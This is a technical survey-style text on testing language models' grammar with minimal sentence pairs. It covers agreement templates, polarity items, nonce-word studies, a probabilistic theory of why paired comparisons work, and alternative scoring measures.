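A template lets the researcher decide exactly which sentences the test will contain. Marvin and Linzen wrote patterns with slots, and a program filled each slot with every word on a list, for a total of about 350,000 pairs. For agreement across a prepositional phrase, the pattern with human subjects is "The [subject] [preposition] the [other noun] [verb]", and these are the lists:

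| Slot | Words |
|---|---|
| Subject | author, pilot, surgeon, farmer, manager, customer, officer, teacher, senator, consultant |
| Preposition | next to, behind, in front of, near, to the side of, across from |
| Other noun | security guard, chef, architect, skater, dancer, minister, taxi driver, assistant, executive, parent |
| Verb | laughs, swims, smiles, is tall, is old, is young, is short |

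The lists allow 10 × 6 × 10 × 7 = 4,200 combinations. Each noun can be singular or plural, which gives four versions of each combination and 16,800 pairs in all. One pair is "The farmer near the parents smiles" and "\*The farmer near the parents smile".

This design deals with the problem of the barking dogs without using nonsense sentences. Parents and farmers can both smile, so the verb's meaning doesn't reveal which noun is its subject. Inanimate subjects like "movie" have their own patterns with suitable verbs, so the program never produces "the apple laughs". The four versions are equally common, so a model that always matches the verb to the nearest noun scores exactly 50% on this pattern, as does one that always picks a singular verb.

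Marvin and Linzen tested an LSTM with the same settings and training text as one of Gulordava and colleagues' English models. Unlike Gulordava and colleagues, they compared the probabilities of whole sentences. They also asked 100 people online to pick the more acceptable sentence in each pair, and excluded 16 who made more than one mistake on ten of the simplest pairs. The table gives the percentage of pairs for which the LSTM assigned the grammatical sentence a higher probability, and the percentage for which people picked it. The tested word is in bold.

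| Construction | Example | LSTM | 5-gram | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement | The author **laughs** | 94% | 79% | 96% |
| In a clause after a verb like "knew" | The bankers knew the officer **smiles** | 99% | 79% | 93% |
| Joined verbs, short | The senator smiles and **laughs** | 90% | 51% | 94% |
| Joined verbs, long | The manager writes in a journal every day and **likes**… | 61% | 50% | 82% |
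| Across a prepositional phrase | The farmer near the parents **smiles** | 57% | 50% | 85% |
| Across a subject relative clause | The officers that love the skater **smile** | 56% | 50% | 88% |
| Across an object relative clause | The farmer that the parents love **swims** | 50% | 50% | 85% |
| The same without "that" | The farmer the parents love **swims** | 52% | 50% | 82% |
| Inside an object relative clause | The farmer that the parents **love** swims | 84% | 50% | 78% |
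| Simple reflexive | The senators embarrassed **themselves** | 83% | 50% | 96% |
| Reflexive across a relative clause | The manager that the architects like doubted **himself** | 55% | 50% | 87% |

(In a subject relative clause, the noun before the clause is the subject of the clause's verb, so the officers do the loving. In an object relative clause it is the object, so the parents love the farmer.)

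The 5-gram model scores 50 or 51% on everything but the two easiest constructions, which suggests that short word sequences contain little information about the correct answer. The LSTM's accuracy is close to people's when the subject is near the verb, but drops to between 50 and 61% when other words separate them. People's accuracy also drops, but only to between 82 and 88%.

People did worse than the LSTM on verbs inside an object relative clause, even though the subject is right next to its verb. The noun that could interfere is the main subject, at the start of the sentence. Marvin and Linzen suggest that an irrelevant noun causes errors in an LSTM mostly when it is close to the verb, while people tend to confuse one subject with another, even a distant one.

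Gulordava and colleagues reported accuracies of 81% and 74% for English LSTMs, far above the 50% that Marvin and Linzen later found across object relative clauses. Marvin and Linzen think their sentences are probably harder than those from a small treebank. The two groups also scored their sentences differently, so the gap doesn't measure difficulty alone.

#### What a score of 50% can hide

A model can score 50% by consistently following a wrong rule, as well as by guessing. Marvin and Linzen therefore split the results for object relative clauses by whether each noun was singular or plural. The last column of the table shows how often the LSTM preferred the sentence with the singular verb, calculated from their figures.

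| Opening | Correct verb | Accuracy | Preferred the singular verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author that the minister likes… | laughs | 83% | 83% |
| The author that the ministers like… | laughs | 51% | 51% |
| The authors that the minister likes… | laugh | 18% | 82% |
| The authors that the ministers like… | laugh | 50% | 50% |

The four accuracies average 50.5%, but the LSTM's choices were not random. It chose the singular verb in 82 or 83% of pairs after "the minister likes" and in 50 or 51% after "the ministers like". Whether the sentence began with "the author" or "the authors" made almost no difference, although only that noun should determine the verb. The LSTM's choices depended on the noun inside the clause, combined with a bias towards singular verbs. Without that bias, it would presumably have chosen the plural verb in most of the sentences with "ministers".

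The 57% for prepositional phrases is an average of very different results. When the subject was a person, the LSTM was right in 85% of pairs if both nouns were singular and in 98 to 100% if both were plural. Its accuracy was only 33% for openings like "the authors next to the security guard", and 8% for openings like "the author next to the security guards". These figures are close to those of a model that always makes the verb agree with the nearest noun, which would score 100% when the nouns match in number and 0% when they differ.

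People's accuracy also varied among the four versions. Across object relative clauses, it ranged from 96% with two singular nouns to 77% with a plural subject and a singular noun in the clause, which is still well above 50%.

### When a pair differs in more than grammar

The two verb forms in an agreement pair are rarely equally common. The models that Michaelov and Arnett tracked at first favored "is" because it is frequent, and they also favored "admire" over "admires" for the same reason. Some models also split "admires" into two pieces but keep "admire" whole. Templates can cancel out such biases by using equal numbers of singular and plural subjects, so that each form is correct half the time.

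Marvin and Linzen's pairs for negative polarity items had no such balance. In the simple ones, the grammatical sentence always began with "no" and the ungrammatical one with a word like "most" ("No students have ever…" and "\*Most students have ever…"). The 5-gram model gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability in only 6% of these pairs. Random guessing would get about half of them right, so something other than grammar was favouring the ungrammatical sentences. Marvin and Linzen think it was the frequency of the first two words, since "most students" is presumably more common than "no students".

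The 5-gram model scored 60% on the longer pairs, such as "No authors that the security guards like have ever been famous" and "\*The authors that no security guards like have ever been famous". This score can't come from grammar either, because "no" is too far from "ever" for a 5-gram model to connect them. This time, the grammatical sentences happened to contain more common word sequences. Both sentences in a pair contain "no" and "the", but the grammatical one has a sequence like "that the chef", which is more common than one like "that no chef", and this more than made up for its rarer opening.

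The LSTM scored 40% on the short pairs and 41% on the long ones, while people scored 98% and 81%. The LSTM may have learned more about polarity items than these scores suggest. When Marvin and Linzen plotted its probabilities word by word for the short pairs, it seemed to favour the grammatical sentence once it reached "ever". But the first words of the ungrammatical sentence were more probable, and the advantage at "ever" was too small to make up for that. Marvin and Linzen acknowledged that this contrast was less successful than the one for agreement. In their 2025 paper on string probability, Hu and colleagues argue more generally that loosely matched pairs can make a model's grammar look worse than it is.

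Hu, Gauthier and colleagues (2020) fixed this test in *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models*. They used four sentences instead of two, all ending in "have had any luck", and compared only the probability of the polarity item "any".

| | Opening | Is "any" grammatical? |
|---|---|---|
| A | No managers that respected the guard… | Yes |
| B | The managers that respected no guard… | No |
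| C | The managers that respected the guard… | No |
| D | No managers that respected no guard… | Yes |

A model passes if it gives "any" a higher probability in A than in C, in D than in B, and in A than in B. How common "no managers" is doesn't enter into it, because the probability of "any" is conditional on the words already read. Comparing A with B checks that "no" is in the right place, since both sentences contain it once. A 5-gram model cannot pass, because the four words before "any" are identical in A and C. Guessing seldom works either: of the 24 possible orderings of four probabilities, only 5 meet all three conditions, or about 21%. (The paper itself gives the chance of passing as 5/32.)

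*RNNs as psycholinguistic subjects* (2018) had already exposed a real error by measuring surprisal at the polarity item. It tested Google's large LSTM and the English LSTM from Gulordava and colleagues. In both models, a "no" inside the relative clause, as in sentence B, significantly lowered the surprisal of "any" and "ever", although it should have had no effect. The LSTMs may have learned a linear rule that any earlier negative word permits "any" or "ever". Marvin and Linzen's scores couldn't have shown this, because word frequency also affected those scores.

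Hu and colleagues made the agreement test stricter in a similar way. A model gets credit only if it chooses the right verb in both "The farmer near the clerks knows" and "The farmers near the clerk know". A model that always prefers the singular verb therefore scores 0% instead of 50%.

### Beyond a short list of words

Controlling the sentences limits their vocabulary. Marvin and Linzen's 16,800 sentence pairs with human subjects and prepositional phrases come from just 33 entries on four lists, so a model can score well on them even if it handles other words badly. Accuracy depended on the choice of words. In simple agreement, their LSTM was right every time with "is" and "are" but only 60% of the time with "swims". A second LSTM, also trained to label words with grammatical categories, was right every time with "himself" and "themselves" in simple sentences but only 49% of the time with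 "herself".

Newman, Ang and colleagues (2021) measured the effect in *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* by keeping the templates and adding verbs. They started with 3,562 verbs and kept those whose singular and plural forms were each a single item in a model's vocabulary. This left 1,265 for GPT-2 XL, the largest version of a transformer that OpenAI released in 2019.

| Construction | GPT-2 XL, original verbs | GPT-2 XL, 1,265 verbs |
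|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement | 100% | 86% |
| In a clause after a verb like "knew" | 89% | 65% |
| Across a prepositional phrase | 96% | 76% |
| Across an object relative clause | 99% | 89% |

With the original verbs, GPT-2 XL was almost perfect on the constructions that the LSTM failed in 2018. With the longer list, its accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points. Some of its apparent errors may be grammatical, because "The officer experience" could continue with "is overwhelming". Newman and colleagues note that this ambiguity doesn't arise when a phrase or clause separates the subject from the verb, but GPT-2 XL's accuracy still fell by 20 points with a phrase and 10 with a clause. The models did best on verbs to which they assigned high probability in the context, so testing only the original verbs had made the rule they learned look more general than it was.

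Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau (2022), in *Does BERT really agree?*, filled Marvin and Linzen's templates with random words, producing nonce sentences like "The gift in the origins reflects". BERT did well on the original sentences. On the nonce sentences, its accuracy dropped only a little when no attractor stood between the subject and the verb, but fell close to 50% when one did.

Lasri and colleagues then took real Wikipedia sentences with the same structures and replaced one word at a time. Changing words close to the verb often lowered BERT's accuracy the most, even when they belonged to a relative clause that should not affect agreement, while changing the subject had little effect. BERT's success with attractors therefore depended partly on the words near the verb. Lasri and colleagues did not test people on these sentences, and people also do worse on nonsense. But Arps and colleagues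 mention a separate comparison on nonce sentences, in which BERT's accuracy generally dropped more than people's.

Current models make fewer mistakes with ordinary words. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) includes subject–verb agreement only as a control, because models already handle it well. It is harder to tell whether they have a general rule or have just seen most nouns with the right verbs, since they have seen almost every common noun many times. One solution is to test a model on a noun it can't have seen.

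*(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (Studdiford and Misra, September 2026) added the words "wug" and "wugs" to the vocabulary of the 2-billion- and 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, a language model that also accepts images. The psychologist Jean Berko invented "wug" in the 1950s to test children's grammar. The model processed each word as a single unit without access to its spelling, so it couldn't use the final "s" to identify the plural. Both words' internal codes started near the average for 28 singular nouns and their plurals, so neither code initially favoured singular or plural. Training could change only these two codes, so whatever the model used to make verbs agree stayed the same.

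The models learned the words from 30 examples, in one of two ways:

- **From pictures.** The model saw one or two imaginary creatures with a caption such as "Look at the wug" or "Look at the wugs". The captions were otherwise identical, so only the picture showed whether the word was singular or plural.
- **From text.** The model read sentences that revealed the number, such as "The wug shook its tail before running away" and "The wugs shook their tails before running away".

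Studdiford and Misra repeated the training 50 times for each method, with different random starting values. They then tested the new words as subjects in the template "The [adjective] [subject] [preposition] the [noun]… [verb]", with zero to three attractors. The test had 700 pairs for each number of attractors, or 2,800 in total. They used 180 verbs and 88 attractor nouns, far more than Marvin and Linzen had. Every verb form was a single item in the vocabulary.

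Both models chose the right verb more often than chance (50%) at every number of attractors, whether they had learned the words from pictures or from text. They did worse than with real nouns, and accuracy fell as attractors were added. The smaller model averaged 74.4% after learning from the original pictures, 67.4% with pictures of a different creature, and 69.5% with plain pink blobs, so its above-chance performance doesn't depend on one set of images, though its accuracy varied between them.

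The picture version comes closest to ruling out memorised combinations, because the model had never encountered "wug" or "wugs" with a verb or any other word that revealed its number. It must have linked the picture to the singular-plural distinction it uses for ordinary nouns. The evidence is limited to English and to two models from one family. The subject is also always the first noun in the template, so a model that simply matched the verb to the first noun would get every pair right. Marvin and Linzen's set did not have this gap.

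## Why compare probabilities, and how should a pair be scored?

Researchers compare the probabilities of two similar sentences because the probability of a single sentence depends more on its meaning, length and words than on its grammar. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, compare "\*The key to the cabinets are on the table" with a longer, grammatical sentence about a key that is too rusty to go into its keyhole. The first has an agreement error, but the error is common and the remark is ordinary, so people almost certainly produce it more often than the second. If two sentences convey the same thing, a difference in their probabilities is more likely to come from grammar. Some linguists think this comparison makes the test too easy.

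### The threshold objection

The dispute began when Dentella, Günther and Leivada asked three language models whether each of 80 sentences was grammatical, and found that the models did little better than chance. *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* (Hu, Mahowald and colleagues, 2024) reports that the models scored at or near the maximum when retested with minimal pairs.

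Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al.*, objected that comparing probabilities replaced the original task with a different one. In their view, a sentence either breaks a rule or doesn't, so nobody should need a second sentence to decide. If surprisal carries information about grammaticality, they argued, ungrammatical sentences should fall above some threshold and grammatical ones below it. They searched for the best threshold for each of two versions of GPT-3, and these classified only 60% and 58% of the sentences correctly. They have also argued that if a model needs a comparison to tell good sentences from bad, it already differs from people.

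Another objection, made in *Language in vivo vs. in silico*, is that a model may give a sentence a lower probability without recognising it as incorrect, since it is people who equate the two. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot distinguish between possible and impossible language* (Leivada and six others, 2025) compared surprisals within pairs in four models and found no pattern unique to ungrammatical sentences. Implausible sentences also have low probabilities, and Wang and colleagues note that probability often separates plausible from implausible sentences better than grammatical from ungrammatical ones.

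A low probability doesn't show what is wrong with a sentence. The researcher has to ensure that only grammar could be wrong in a minimal pair, so the method depends on how well the two sentences match in everything else.

### Messages and errors

Hu and colleagues worked out a theory of this matching in their paper on string probability, which appeared in its journal version in January 2026. They treat every string of words as the result of two hidden factors. One is the message $m$ that someone wants to convey. The other is whether that person expresses it grammatically ($g = 1$) or makes an error ($g = 0$). The probability of a string $s$ is the sum over all the ways it could have come about:

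$P(s) = \sum_{m} \sum_{g \in \{0,1\}} P(s \mid m, g) \, P(g \mid m) \, P(m)$

The theory assumes that each message has exactly one grammatical wording. A string is grammatical if it is the error-free wording of some message, and ungrammatical otherwise.

People make errors with a small probability $\epsilon$, and each error is one of $K$ possible slips. After one error, they make another with probability $\epsilon$, and so on. The chance that a message comes out as a particular string $d$ errors away from its correct wording is then roughly $(1-\epsilon)(\epsilon/K)^d$. If we ignore other messages that might lie behind the same strings, a grammatical sentence $s$ and a version $s'$ with one error have these probabilities:

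$P(s) \approx (1-\epsilon) \, P(m) \qquad P(s') \approx (1-\epsilon) \, \frac{\epsilon}{K} \, P(m)$

Dividing the first by the second gives $K/\epsilon$. The probability of the message cancels out, so a pair can show how much the error lowers a sentence's probability.

Suppose people make an error in 1% of messages, and ten errors are possible, all equally likely. Each grammatical sentence is then about 1,000 times as probable as a version with one particular error, a difference of about 10 bits of surprisal. The table applies this to two invented messages.

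| Message | Surprisal of the grammatical sentence | Surprisal with one error |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 20 bits | 30 bits |
| Rare | 32 bits | 42 bits |

A model with these surprisals gets both pairs right, but no probability threshold can separate the two grammatical sentences from the two ungrammatical ones, because the common message with an error (30 bits) is more probable than the rare message without one (32 bits). The same model would make errors in only about 1% of what it wrote. This helps explain why current models write almost entirely grammatical text even though their probabilities separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly, a combination that Hu and colleagues find counterintuitive.

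The theory also leads to a definition of a minimal pair:

- One sentence is the grammatical wording of a message.
- The other sentence is ungrammatical, and that same message is very probably the one behind it.
- Exactly one error separates the two.

"Cordelia went to the store herself" and "\*He went to the store herself" do not meet this definition. A model may well assign a higher probability to the second, because people write "he" far more often than "Cordelia". This would not show that the model lacks the rule for reflexives.

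#### "The moon emerges"

Hu and colleagues illustrate the theory with the eight strings that can be made from "The" or "A", "moon" or "moons", and "emerge" or "emerges". Three are grammatical: "The moon emerges", "A moon emerges" and "The moons emerge". Because Earth has one moon, people are more likely to write about the moon than about a moon, and least likely to write about several moons.

GPT-2 gives the three grammatical strings lower surprisal on average than the other five. But it also tends to give lower surprisal to strings about a single moon, and it gives "\*The moon emerge" lower surprisal than "The moons emerge". The ungrammatical string is more probable because it suggests a more probable message.

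This example also shows a problem with the definition. Hu and colleagues count seven minimal pairs among the eight strings, including this one, since changing "moons" to "moon" is a single edit. But "\*The moon emerge" is also one edit from "The moon emerges", which is more likely what the speaker meant. On a strict reading, "The moons emerge" and "\*The moon emerge" don't share a message, so they aren't a minimal pair.

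Ordinary agreement tests have the same ambiguity. "\*The farmer near the parents smile" could be an ungrammatical version of either "The farmer near the parents smiles" or "The farmers near the parents smile". Marvin and Linzen balanced singular and plural subjects, but each pair is still ambiguous.

### Three predictions

Hu and colleagues derived three predictions from the theory and tested them on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. They used GPT-2 and the much larger Llama-3-70B for English, and two models with 102 million and 8 billion parameters for Chinese.

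**The two probabilities in a pair should rise and fall together.** According to the theory, an ungrammatical sentence should get most of its probability from its message, as its grammatical partner does. If grammar alone determined probability, all ungrammatical sentences would have about the same probability, close to zero. The log probabilities in a pair were strongly correlated in both languages, and the correlation generally weakened as the two sentences became less similar in meaning. Hu and colleagues measured this similarity with a separate network that represents each sentence as a list of numbers. These results are fairly weak support for the theory, because two sentences that share most of their words would have correlated probabilities even in a model that only counted how common each word is.

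**Larger differences in probability should go with larger differences in human ratings.** When two sentences share a message, its plausibility should cancel out of both the probabilities and the ratings, so that both differences reflect the error. The English pairs came from articles in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*, and the Chinese pairs from a syntax textbook. People had rated each sentence separately on a seven-point scale. Some published pairs were very loosely matched. One paired a grammatical sentence about apples falling a short way with "\*The submarine emerged an abrupt emergence". Hu and colleagues therefore dropped the quarter of pairs that needed the most edits to turn one sentence into the other.

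Differences in probability correlated with differences in ratings in both languages. According to the theory, this correlation should also weaken as the meanings of the paired sentences diverge. It did in English, but the Chinese data showed no clear trend. Hu and colleagues suggest that the Chinese pairs varied less in how well they matched, that Chinese speakers' judgments may reflect somewhat different factors, or that the network measuring similarity was worse in Chinese. The Chinese set was also small, with 213 pairs before filtering. Dividing the remaining pairs into ten groups left about 16 in each, too few to estimate a correlation precisely. The Chinese result therefore doesn't support this part of the theory, but it is only weak evidence against it.

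**Unpaired sentences may separate poorly.** To test this, Hu and colleagues pooled the sentences and calculated the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one:

$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-} \sum_{s} \sum_{s'} \mathbb{1}[f(s) > f(s')]$

Here $f$ is the score, $s$ runs over the $n_+$ grammatical sentences, $s'$ runs over the $n_-$ ungrammatical ones, and $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Ties count as half. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Pairwise accuracy makes the same comparison, but only between each grammatical sentence and its own partner. The four invented sentences above have an AUC of 0.75, because the grammatical sentence is more probable in three of the four combinations.

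The models chose correctly in about 80% of pairs, but their AUC on pooled sentences never exceeded 0.75, even after various corrections for length and word frequency. Wang and colleagues' comparison is cleaner because they calculated both measures on the same sentences with the same score, the average log probability per token (a word or piece of a word).

| Model | Dutch, pairs | Dutch, AUC | Chinese, pairs | Chinese, AUC |
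|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 75% | 0.58 | 59% | 0.55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84% | 0.62 | 65% | 0.57 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 82% | 0.61 | 61% | 0.57 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 86% | 0.63 | 62% | 0.58 |

Pairing makes a large difference in Dutch and a small one in Chinese, where the models also do poorly on pairs. On a set of unpaired Russian sentences, the AUC was between 0.44 and 0.47, so the ungrammatical sentences tended to score slightly higher. This is consistent with the theory, since the ungrammatical sentences in a collection may happen to convey more likely messages.

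It also explains how a model can be perfect on pairs and still have a low AUC. A grammatical sentence with message $m_g$ is more probable than an ungrammatical one with message $m_u$ when

$\log P(m_g) - \log P(m_u) > \log \epsilon - \log K$

The right-hand side is negative because errors are rare. If the messages are the same, the left-hand side is zero and the grammatical sentence is always more probable. Otherwise, the result depends on how much messages vary in probability. Suppose that an error adds 10 bits of surprisal, as before, and that the surprisals of messages follow a bell curve. The AUC is 0.75 if their standard deviation is 10.5 bits, and only 0.64 if it is 20 bits. In both cases, the model ranks every pair correctly.

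### How much depends on the assumptions?

The assumption that each message has only one grammatical wording is false in the everyday sense of "message". "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" describe the same event. Hu and colleagues therefore count the choice of construction as part of the message. This keeps the mathematics simple, but it makes the probability of a message hard to measure separately from the probability of its wording. Whenever a model assigns a higher probability to the ungrammatical sentence in a pair, a defender of the theory can say that the two messages weren't the same. Researchers can test the theory only if they judge how well a pair matches before they see the model's probabilities.

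The theory also assumes that the chance of an error doesn't vary much from one message to another. But people make more agreement errors after an attractor, as in "the keys to the cabinet is", and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that complicated nested sentences may also produce more errors. An error therefore probably lowers a sentence's probability least in the sentences that targeted tests rely on most. As long as people use the correct verb more often than the wrong one, a model that had learned their habits accurately should still give the correct verb a higher probability, but by a smaller margin.

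Finally, the equations describe text that people write, so they apply to a model only if its probabilities are close to those of real text. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) found conditions in which every model they tested did worse than chance at ranking unlikely events above impossible ones. For example, the models gave "the car was given a parking ticket by the brake" a higher probability than "the car was given a parking ticket by the explorer", presumably because brakes have more to do with cars. In *Event Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Kauf and colleagues (2023) found that models' scores reflect surface features of a sentence as well as its plausibility, and are less consistent across synonymous sentences than across active and passive versions. Such distortions should affect both sentences in a close minimal pair about equally, but they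 matter more when the two sentences contain different content words.

The theory answers the threshold objection. A model that had learned a rule perfectly could still fail to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences when they are unpaired. A model that hadn't learned the rule would also separate them poorly, so poor separation is not evidence for or against the model having the rule. The theory does not show that a model can judge a single sentence as people do. Wang and colleagues got better separation from a classifier that reads the models' internal activations, which suggests that the output probabilities leave out some of what a model represents.

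Leivada and colleagues also consider it a double standard to judge people on single sentences and models on pairs. Hu and colleagues reply that a test has to suit the test-taker. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, similarly warn against overlooking factors that can make a competent model perform badly. Leivada and colleagues' objection is stronger when a study calls models "human-like" but compares people's ratings with models' probabilities. It is weaker against Marvin and Linzen, who had people choose between the same two sentences as the models.

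### Choosing a score

Even with a well-matched pair, researchers have to decide which probabilities to compare. The simplest choice is the probability of the **critical word**, the first word that makes one of the sentences ungrammatical. In an agreement pair, this is the verb. The words before it are the same in both sentences, so any difference in probability comes from the form of the verb. A drawback is that one form may be more common overall.

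The probability of the **whole sentence** also includes the words after the critical one, which an error may also affect. But it is also changed by any accidental differences elsewhere in the sentence, which caused the problem with Marvin and Linzen's "no students" and "most students".

Other scores correct for length or word frequency. In these formulas, $N$ is the number of tokens, $|V|$ is the vocabulary size, and $p(w_i)$ is the frequency of token $w_i$ in general text.

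| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
| Critical word | $\log P(w_k \mid w_1 \dots w_{k-1})$ |
| Whole sentence | $\log P(s) = \sum_i \log P(w_i \mid w_1 \dots w_{i-1})$ |
| Mean per token | $\frac{1}{N} \log P(s)$ |
| Uniform correction | $\log P(s) + N \log \lvert V \rvert$ |
| Frequency correction | $\log P(s) - \sum_i \log p(w_i)$ |
| SLOR | $\frac{1}{N} \left( \log P(s) - \sum_i \log p(w_i) \right)$ |

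The two corrections compare the model with a process that picks tokens at random. In the uniform version, every token is equally likely, and in the frequency version, common tokens are more likely. SLOR, the syntactic log-odds ratio, divides the frequency correction by the number of tokens. It therefore measures how much, on average, the context raises a token's probability above what its frequency alone would give. Rare words like "yak" no longer lower a sentence's score merely for being rare.

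This example shows how the scores work on "The farmer near the parents admires art" and "\*The farmer near the parents admire art". Some models split "admires" into two tokens but keep "admire" whole. The surprisals in this example are invented.

| Part of the sentence | Surprisal in context | Surprisal from frequency alone |
|---|---|---|
| The farmer near the parents (5 tokens) | 30 | 45 |
| admires (2 tokens) | 11 | 25 |
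| admire (1 token) | 10 | 18 |
| art, after "admires" | 7 | 12 |
| art, after "admire" | 9 | 12 |

Log probability is the negative of surprisal, so the whole grammatical sentence scores −(30 + 11 + 7) = −48 and the ungrammatical one scores −(30 + 10 + 9) = −49. The uniform correction is about 15.6 bits per token, based on GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

| Score (higher is better) | Grammatical | Ungrammatical | Does the model pass? |
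|---|---|---|---|
| Critical word | −11 | −10 | No |
| Whole sentence | −48 | −49 | Yes |
| Mean per token | −6.0 | −7.0 | Yes |
| Uniform correction | 76.9 | 60.3 | Yes |
| Frequency correction | 34 | 26 | Yes |
| SLOR | 4.25 | 3.71 | Yes |

The model fails on the critical word because "admire" is the more common form, and passes on the whole sentence because "art" is less expected after the wrong verb. Both margins are only 1 bit. The wider margin in the mean comes mostly from the extra token. If both sentences had a total surprisal of 48 bits, the ungrammatical one would still have a worse mean, because its total is divided by seven tokens instead of eight. The uniform correction adds a 15.6-bit bonus for the extra token, which is far more than the model's actual preference.

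Dividing by length can distort the result, but only when the two sentences have different numbers of tokens. Newman and colleagues avoided the problem by using only verbs whose two forms are each a single token.

These corrections are more useful for unpaired sentences, which can differ greatly in length and vocabulary. The mean and SLOR separated such sentences best in Hu and colleagues' tests, though still poorly. Lau and colleagues found SLOR the best predictor of human acceptability ratings, but *Do We Need Neural Models to Explain Human Judgments of Acceptability?* (2019) reports that SLOR did not work well with the models tested there.

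None of the corrections removes the influence of style. According to *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026), probabilities can be less reliable than direct questions when the test sentences are unlike what a model would normally write. For close minimal pairs, the probability of the critical word is usually the clearest score, as long as the test balances the two forms.

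### Four sentences instead of two

Filler-gap dependencies are harder to score because the gap is a missing word, which has no probability to measure. In *What do RNN Language Models Learn about Filler-Gap Dependencies?*, Wilcox, Levy and colleagues (2018) solved this with a factorial design, which tests every combination of two factors. The factors are whether the sentence has a filler ("what" instead of "that") and whether it has a gap (no object after "devoured"). The surprisals in the table are invented.

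| | Sentence | Filler | Gap | Surprisal of "at sunrise" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | I know that the lion devoured a gazelle at sunrise. | No | No | 10 bits |
| B | \*I know what the lion devoured a gazelle at sunrise. | Yes | No | 12 bits |
| C | \*I know that the lion devoured at sunrise. | No | Yes | 15 bits |
| D | I know what the lion devoured at sunrise. | Yes | Yes | 11 bits |

A model that has learned the dependency should find "at sunrise" less surprising in D than in C, since a gap needs a filler. But comparing only these two would not be enough, because "what" might make "at sunrise" more likely in any sentence. A and B check for this. Their object is present, so "what" should make the rest of the sentence more surprising, not less. Wilcox and colleagues combine both comparisons into one number, the licensing interaction:

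$(S_B - S_A) - (S_D - S_C)$

With the invented surprisals, this is (12 − 10) − (11 − 15) = 6 bits. If "what" made every continuation 3 bits more surprising, B and D would both rise by 3 and the interaction would still be 6. It would also stay the same if missing objects were more surprising in general, because C and D would rise equally. The interaction therefore measures how much the filler's effect on surprisal depends on whether there is a gap.

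Wilcox and colleagues measured surprisal just after the position of the gap, and also summed it from there to the end of the clause. The sum is useful because B could still continue grammatically, as in "I know what the lion devoured a gazelle with", so the surprisal may be spread over several words.

Google's large LSTM and the English LSTM from Gulordava and colleagues both showed a clear interaction, whether the gap was a subject, a direct object or the object of a preposition. A 5-gram model had an interaction of exactly zero because the filler was too far back for it to use. Adding up to 12 words between the filler and the gap did not consistently weaken the LSTMs' interaction. Adding a second gap did weaken it, as it should, because one filler normally allows only one gap, so "I know what devoured at sunrise" is ungrammatical.

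The design also works for islands. A gap inside an island is ungrammatical even with a filler, so the filler should no longer help and the interaction should fall to zero. The LSTMs showed evidence of three of the four types of island in the study, including clauses that depend on a noun, as in "\*Who did you hear the rumour that Mary saw?" Researchers often accept a significant fall instead of requiring zero. *What Syntactic Structures block Dependencies in RNN Language Models?* (2019) gives about 4 bits as a typical interaction in simple sentences, so a fall to 2 bits could count as evidence of an island even though the filler still had some effect.

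The interaction can also hide which half of the dependency a model has learned. In the example, 2 of the 6 bits come from the difference between A and B, and 4 from the difference between C and D. A model that learned only that gaps need fillers, and not that fillers need gaps, could reach the same total with 0 bits from the first difference and 6 from the second. For this reason, *Hierarchical Representation in Neural Language Models* (2019) reports the two differences separately. The tests of "any" by Hu and colleagues in 2020 likewise required a model to get each of several comparisons right.

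Wilcox and colleagues wanted to find out whether the models link fillers to gaps at all. They did not use the interaction to classify sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical.

### Any verb, or the verbs a model would use?

A pair tests only one verb in each context. Newman and colleagues, whose longer verb list lowered GPT-2 XL's scores, argue that researchers may use such a test to measure either of two things. One is **systematicity**, which is whether the model can choose the right form of any verb in that context. The other is **likely behaviour**, which is whether the verb the model produces will have the right form if it continues the sentence itself.

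Newman and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model with only two verbs, "be" and "exist". After "The keys to the cabinet", the model gives "are" a higher probability than "is", but wrongly gives "exists" a higher probability than "exist". It scores 100% on a test that uses only "be" and 50% on a test of both verbs. If "are" and "exist" together have 70% of the probability, the model will produce a correct verb 70% of the time.

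They define a separate score for each question. For a context $c$ and a list $L$ of verbs, let $v_+$ be the correct form of a verb and $v_-$ the incorrect one. The equally weighted score (EW) measures systematicity by counting every verb once:

$\text{EW} = \frac{1}{|L|} \sum_{v \in L} \mathbb{1}[P(v_+ \mid c) > P(v_- \mid c)]$

The model-weighted score (MW) measures likely behaviour by adding up probabilities:

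$\text{MW} = \frac{\sum_{v \in L} P(v_+ \mid c)}{\sum_{v \in L} \left[ P(v_+ \mid c) + P(v_- \mid c) \right]}$

Both scores are averages over many contexts. The table gives them for GPT-2 XL and a large version of BERT on Marvin and Linzen's templates. The models' verb lists differ, so the table is best used to compare the two scores of the same model.

| Construction | BERT, EW | BERT, MW | GPT-2 XL, EW | GPT-2 XL, MW |
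|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement | 94% | 99% | 86% | 90% |
| In a clause after a verb like "knew" | 67% | 92% | 65% | 96% |
| Across a prepositional phrase | 83% | 91% | 76% | 84% |
| Across a subject relative clause | 84% | 87% | 77% | 82% |
| Across an object relative clause | 88% | 91% | 89% | 95% |
| Inside an object relative clause | 95% | 93% | 88% | 91% |

MW is higher in all but one case, because the models' errors are mostly on verbs they would rarely produce. The difference is largest after verbs like "knew", where GPT-2 XL gets 65% of verbs right but would produce a correct form 96% of the time.

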